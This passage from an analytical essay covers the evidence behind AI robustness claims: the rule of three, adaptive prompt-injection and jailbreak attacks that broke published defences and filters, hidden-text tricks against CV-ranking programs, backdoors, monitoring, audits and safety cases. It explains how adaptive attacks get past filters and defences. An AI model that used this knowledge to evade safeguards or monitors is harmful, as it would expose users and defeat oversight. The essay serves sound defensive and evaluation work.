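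*Lost in Vagueness* proposes combining the two levels. General standards would set common principles and terms, and standards for each domain would identify its particular risks and suitable methods. Providers could add new methods and lessons to a shared collection that is updated faster than a standard. Separate projects on evaluating computer vision and language processing already take some steps in this direction, but they divide the field by technical task. A standard for language processing could help the ranking company measure accuracy, but it probably couldn't help the company decide how many honest applicants can be allowed to lose their place.

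The layered approach seems better, provided the general standards come first and the committee writes specific ones where mistakes are most serious. The shared collection would be especially useful against attacks, because a new way of hiding text can spread in weeks, while a standard takes years to write. Attackers could also read the collection and avoid the tricks that companies test for, though many of those tricks already circulate in online videos.

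## Where testing and assurance fall short

If a provider adds hidden text to 300 randomly chosen CVs and none reaches the top twenty, it can be about 95% confident that its ranking program fails on fewer than 1% of such CVs. This result doesn't justify telling customers that applicants can't trick the program, because 300 is a small sample and real applicants choose their own tricks.

### What a clean result supports

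If the program failed on 1% of such CVs, the chance of 300 clean results in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So 300 clean results give about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. After n clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate at that confidence is roughly 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. In 1983 James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained the rule to doctors, who face the same question when a treatment has harmed none of its first patients.

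A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can try again. Someone who succeeds on 1% of independent tries has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. The table shows the worst case that a clean test leaves open:

| Independent tests without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
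| 100 | 3.0% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | 13% | 76% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

Clean test results give a buyer fair evidence about common failures but almost none about rare, catastrophic ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows this by comparing two possible failure rates. A run of 300 clean tests is about 4.5 times as likely if the program fails 0.5% of the time as if it fails 1% of the time, which is decent evidence for the lower rate. If the two rates are 0.005% and 0.01%, the same run is only 1.5% more likely under the lower one.

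Showing that a model has improved takes even more data. Kaur calculates that a developer needs to test each version of its model with about 3,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, contains 520 prompts.

The provider also has to say what it counted. Kaur's example is the safety report for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that was more harmful than a refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, but the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. Users would want to know the rate per response, because they receive individual responses.

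### Why attackers do better than the formula suggests

The rule of three assumes independent tests. Testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so the results within each template tend to agree. If the 300 CVs came from 12 tricks with 25 versions each, even a weak correlation of 0.1 within each trick would make them equivalent to only about 88 independent tests. The limit would rise from 1% to about 3.4%. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but it always raises the limit. The limit also doesn't cover tricks that the testers left out, such as text in an undisplayed PDF layer.

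Attackers exploit both problems by choosing their inputs. An average failure rate of 1% could mean that every CV layout has a 1% chance of letting a trick through, or that one layout in 100 lets it through every time. A test that tries each layout once would give about the same score in both cases. But in the second case, an applicant who finds the weak layout succeeds on every try and can share it online. The 63% estimate for at least one success in 100 tries is then far too low, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier tries.

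An expert tester can imitate this by adjusting each attempt based on the last result. Kaur points out that 100 such attempts count as one trial, because each depends on the one before. For a second trial, the provider has to start again with a different tester who hasn't seen the first tester's notes.

A failed campaign is informative only if the testers would have beaten a weaker system. The provider can check this by giving them a copy of the program with the hidden-text filter switched off, without telling them. Suppose they would beat a weak program in 90% of campaigns and a strong one in 10%. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely with the strong program as with the weak one. If they would beat the strong program in 85% of campaigns, the ratio falls to 1.5, so a single failed campaign is weak evidence of which program they faced. Developers often have suitable weakened models,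 according to Kaur, but almost never publish how often their testers beat them.

Even without a clever attacker, the large number of queries a deployed system receives can expose failures that a small test would miss. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such failures. They measured the probability that each query produces a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the first ten answers are harmless. They took the ten riskiest queries, fitted a line that shows how the highest risk grows with the number of queries, and extended it. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases.

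That method is crude, but more useful than reporting zero failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a formula for the same problem. If a share F of queries stays below some level of risk, the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F at 99.99% and 10,000 queries, the chance is again 63%. Both methods assume that future queries resemble the test queries, but attackers have every reason to send different ones.

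### Defences that passed their authors' tests

In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner re-examined defences for image models that a leading conference had just accepted and broke seven of them, as Talluri recounts. Some of the defences contained random steps, or steps that hid which small change to an image would raise the model's error fastest, so the usual attack failed. The adversarial examples still existed, and the researchers found them by averaging over the randomness or replacing the steps that hid this information with smooth approximations.

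Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 defended models. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. Later researchers designed an attack that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Talluri mentions bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks, so even a mathematical certificate can be wrong if the software that checks it is faulty.

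A language model defence can do well in its original tests and still fail against new attacks. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*). In the original tests, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

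In every attack, the attacker proposed some texts, tried them on the defended model, scored the results and used the best texts to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues automated this process in three ways. They calculated promising changes to the text, trained an attacking model with rewards, and had a language model vary and select candidate texts. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the method that seemed most likely to work.

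Two of the defences rely on prompts that either remind the model which text to trust or repeat the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. Three of four filters that look for malicious text let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the best filter, PIGuard, let through 71%.

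Keeping the MELON defence secret helped only a little. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the model still takes the same action. An attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who had its full description succeeded 95% of the time.

These tests were severe because the attackers had generous computing power and the automated attack on the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a real product might hide. Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test set-up, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. They still recommend filters as one layer of protection because filters stop unsophisticated attackers. But a company that had relied on the original papers would have badly underestimated its risk.

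Testing with automated attacks alone would also have understated the vulnerability. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues warn that the models often used to grade answers can make mistakes. If a grader misses one failure in five at random, 300 tests with no recorded failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.25%, rather than the 1% a perfect grader would support.

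Researchers who know this history can still repeat it. Wagner, who helped break the seven image defences in 2018, is also an author of MetaSecAlign and StruQ, both among the 12 defences broken in 2025.

### Later tests and defences that held

Studies from 2026 broadly confirm that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, though with smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. On average, the best fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time, while the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. On another small model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

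*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from models over hundreds of rounds. It made more than 20,000 attempts against nine set-ups, and every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. The defence that held was a filter in ordinary code that checks each answer before the user sees it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attempts.

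The rule of three would put the filter's failure rate below 0.02%, but the 15,000 attacks built on one another, so they count as far fewer independent trials. A better reason for confidence is that the filter is ordinary code, so an attacker's instructions can't override its rules. The task also suits such a filter, because a developer knows in advance which secrets to look for. The ranking program could not use a list of forbidden strings to determine whether an applicant deserves a high score.

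*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks every action an assistant tries to take against a list of permissions. Progent reduced the average success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack the researchers wrote specifically to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time, so adapting the attack didn't help. The experiment used one weak model and one hand-written adaptive attack, and the researchers don't think it proves that such defences hold in general. They also point out that most evidence for this type of defence comes from fixed attacks, as it did for the 12 defences before 2025.

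Strict rules can also stop an assistant from doing its job. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports a new test of CaMeL, a design that separates planning from reading outside text. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. CaMeL's developers had reported a much smaller drop in usefulness, from 84% of tasks completed without protection to 77% with it. *The LLMbda Calculus* also describes another design, RANDORI, with near-perfect security and normal usefulness, so the trade-off may not be permanent.

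### Tests of models and tests of products

Most of these figures come from tests of a model with one defence, not the complete product a customer buys. Kurakin and colleagues also ran a small test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outer defences switched on. A simpler version of their attack, with 25 attempts per scenario, succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios, compared with 97 of 100 in the main experiments. The outer defences probably account for some of the difference, but the scenarios, the attacking model and the number of attempts also differed. A company deciding whether to build on Gemini therefore can't tell from these numbers how much protection it would lose without the outer defences.

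Owotogbe and colleagues found the same problem in robustness research in general. Failures can arise from a model's interactions with databases, other software and users, so a good score for the model may be weak evidence of how well the product works. Their requirements for auditors include tracing selected failures through every layer. Where a supplier won't let the auditor examine a component, the audit report should state how this limits the conclusion.

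### From legal duties to checks

Two studies have tried to turn the AI Act into a list of things an assessor can verify. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the duties for high-risk systems into 48 smaller requirements and matches them with 66 checks. Nine of the checks cover privacy and data governance, and one covers robustness to attacks. For that one, the assessor examines whether the provider has carried out red teaming.

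An assessor could tick that box for any of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, because the check doesn't specify the attacker's skill, the number of attempts or an acceptable success rate. Buscemi and colleagues also applied their list to a system that the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles. Under red teaming, they record that testers used synthetic attacks, including manipulated timing messages, but not how many succeeded. The researchers present the list as a starting point, so others could still add pass marks.

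Of the 87 requirements Schnitzer and colleagues identified, 27 address a specific way AI goes wrong, 40 call for a process and 20 call for a document. The risks include poisoned data and feedback loops, but the requirements do not explicitly mention distribution shift, which causes many ordinary faults.

The count depends on judgment. The four people who made it work at the same institution, and they agreed least often about which requirements belonged among the 27. Article 9 requires providers to look for every foreseeable risk, so a process can also uncover risks that the law doesn't name. A product can still have complete paperwork and fail whenever a hospital buys a new scanner.

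Without an agreed pass mark, two honest reports may not be comparable. One might give accuracy under random noise and the other accuracy under attack, each using a different standard for an acceptable result. Owotogbe and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the measure, the test conditions and the acceptance rule. More than 80% of the practitioners' ratings were in favour of the proposed requirements, but nobody has yet tried them in a real audit.

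### Results that go out of date

A test report describes how one version of a product held up against the attackers available at the time. Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 4 Argon with three weaker models and with Argon itself. If they had used only the weaker models, Argon would have earned a near-perfect score after 150 attempts.

The system being attacked can change as well. If the ranking company rents its language model, the supplier may replace it with a version that reads CVs better but follows hidden commands more readily. The company can ask for a version that stays the same between upgrades and rerun its 300 CVs before each upgrade, which costs little. Repeating a competition with 500 human attackers each time would be impractical. The company could sensibly run the cheap tests after every change and bring in experts after major changes or when somebody publishes a new type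 of attack.

Kurakin and colleagues note that researchers rarely release their best attack programs, because criminals could use them. The one adaptive attack that Kurakin's team could easily reproduce succeeded in only 2 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash. A provider that tests with publicly available attacks may therefore face stronger attacks in deployment than the ones it tested.

### Outside access and qualified people

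The provider of a ranking program will usually assess its own product, and no outside party has to repeat the test. Developers of the largest models publish more, but often not enough for a reader to check their claims. In a preliminary review of nine published safety documents, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials.

How much an outside auditor can establish depends on their access to the system. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish auditors who can only send inputs and see outputs, auditors who can inspect the model's parameters, and auditors who can also see code, training data and internal test results. An auditor with only the first kind of access could find that white text raises scores, but would have little chance of finding a backdoor that responds to one odd phrase. An auditor with the training data could at least search for it. Independent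 testers who work without permission may also face legal trouble.

An outside firm has less reason than the provider's own employees to protect the company, but it also knows less about the system's history and weak points. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest disclosing who chose and paid the auditor and whether the auditor helped build the system. Disclosure won't remove the conflict of interest when a firm hopes for next year's contract, but it lets buyers take that conflict into account.

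Good auditors are hard to find because the work combines machine learning, security, statistics, law and knowledge of the field where the system is used. A recruitment expert may not notice a flaw in the statistics, and a security expert may not know which ranking errors amount to discrimination. Buscemi and colleagues mention the gradual appointment of notified bodies and uneven readiness among EU countries. No count of qualified assessors seems to exist, so any estimate of the shortage is a guess. One small sign of it is that Carlini took part in both the 2018 and the 2025 re-evaluations.

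Using AI to generate attacks could relieve part of the shortage, since Kurakin and colleagues did not need a person to write each one. People would still have to decide which harms to test for and whether the results are acceptable.

### Databases built for ordinary software

A public catalogue called CVE lists flaws found in ordinary software, giving each a number and naming the affected products and, usually, versions. A hospital can check its own software against the list and install the updates it needs. EchoLeak has a CVE number, and the format suits the parts of the attack that relied on ordinary bugs, such as the faulty link filter.

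The format for recording software vulnerabilities suits weaknesses in learned models less well than flaws in ordinary code. Suppose a certain wording makes nine models from five companies ignore their instructions on one attempt in 20. It isn't obvious whether that is one flaw or nine. Retraining might reduce the rate to one in 500, and nobody could say whether that counted as a fix. The usual severity score covers how complex an attack is but not how often it works. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the customer may not know which version it is using.

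MITRE, the American non-profit that runs CVE, also maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI. Talluri notes that ATLAS now includes case studies on malicious agents and on compromised servers that supply agents with tools. The catalogue helps a provider decide what to test. But a buyer who wants to know whether a particular assistant is still vulnerable to a particular attack needs something closer to a record of test results, with the model version, the number of attempts and the date.

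### Reasonable care without immunity

Defenders of current practice can fairly reply that products in other fields aren't expected to be perfect. A provider should show that it took reasonable care and that a successful attack would do limited damage. By that standard, an attack that works once in 1,000 tries doesn't discredit a product, and a test with a known margin of error is acceptable evidence.

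Medicine supports this reply, at least for faults. Kaur recalls that regulators took the absence of harm in small drug trials as evidence of safety until disasters such as thalidomide. They kept using trials but began to require that each be large enough to support the claim being made, with the plan fixed in advance. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a certain side effect, it may still occur in one patient in 1,000, so doctors keep reporting problems after the drug goes on sale.

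AI testing differs from a drug trial because an attacker can study the test report to find where the system fails. Testing safes against burglary is a closer comparison. Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing company, has rated safes for decades. To earn a TL-30 rating, a safe's door must withstand 30 minutes of working time by testers who have studied the design and use specified tools. An owner can then arrange for an alarm to bring the police within 30 minutes. The rating specifies who attacked the safe, with what and for how long, without guaranteeing that the safe is unbreakable. Most reports on AI products leave out these details.

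The comparison also shows a weakness in the reply. A burglar has to spend those 30 minutes in front of each safe, at the risk of arrest. An attacker can buy the same popular email assistant that the victims use, practise in private for a month and then send the successful message to 100,000 inboxes in a minute. The damage may be done everywhere by the time the first victim complains. A claim of limited damage therefore has to cover the total across all customers, and a provider that can't state a limit on that total has shown only that the first successful attack takes some effort.

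### Comparing the remedies

For an assistant that can act, permissions are the best place to start despite the inconvenience, because an attacker can't get past them by wording an attack better. They can also cap the total damage. Suppose ordinary code limits each customer's assistant to one payment a day to a new recipient, of at most €500. An attacker who emails 100,000 customers could still steal €50 million, so the provider might also halt all payments to any account that suddenly starts receiving them from many customers.

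Permissions do little to protect the ranking program, so its provider depends more on adaptive testing. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses in time to repair them, but they can't show that none remain. It makes sense to have the provider's own engineers attack the program first, since they know the design, and to save expensive outside experts for what the engineers can't break.

Continuous monitoring makes up for some of what the tests miss. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the provider blocks an account after ten failures, the attacker's chance of succeeding falls from 63% over 100 attempts to less than 10%. This works only if the provider recognises the failed attempts and the attacker can't easily open new accounts. For example, a job applicant who tries an attack in one CV to each of 100 employers would not reach the limit at any of them. Monitoring also requires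 someone to be available at all hours with the authority to switch the product off.

A structured safety argument, often called a safety case, connects these measures. It starts with a claim such as "no email from a stranger can make the assistant pay a new recipient more than €500". The provider breaks this into smaller claims: the payment code enforces the limit, no other tool can move money, and nobody can raise the limit by email. Each needs its own evidence. In looking for it, the provider might discover that the assistant can also buy gift cards through its web browser, which even 10,000 successful tests of the payment tool would not reveal.

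Industries such as nuclear power and offshore oil have long used safety cases, but these can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the main dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. An AI provider that writes its safety case after deciding to sell a system may be tempted to make the same assumption.

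Independent audit is the natural check on that temptation, and it works best when the provider has already made a claim precise enough to challenge. The auditor should see the results of every test campaign, including the bad ones. If a program fails 1% of the time and its provider runs ten separate campaigns of 300 tests, at least one campaign has about a 40% chance of showing no failures. Kaur recommends that developers register their test plans and pass marks in advance, which would let an auditor ask for the results of any campaigns the provider left out.
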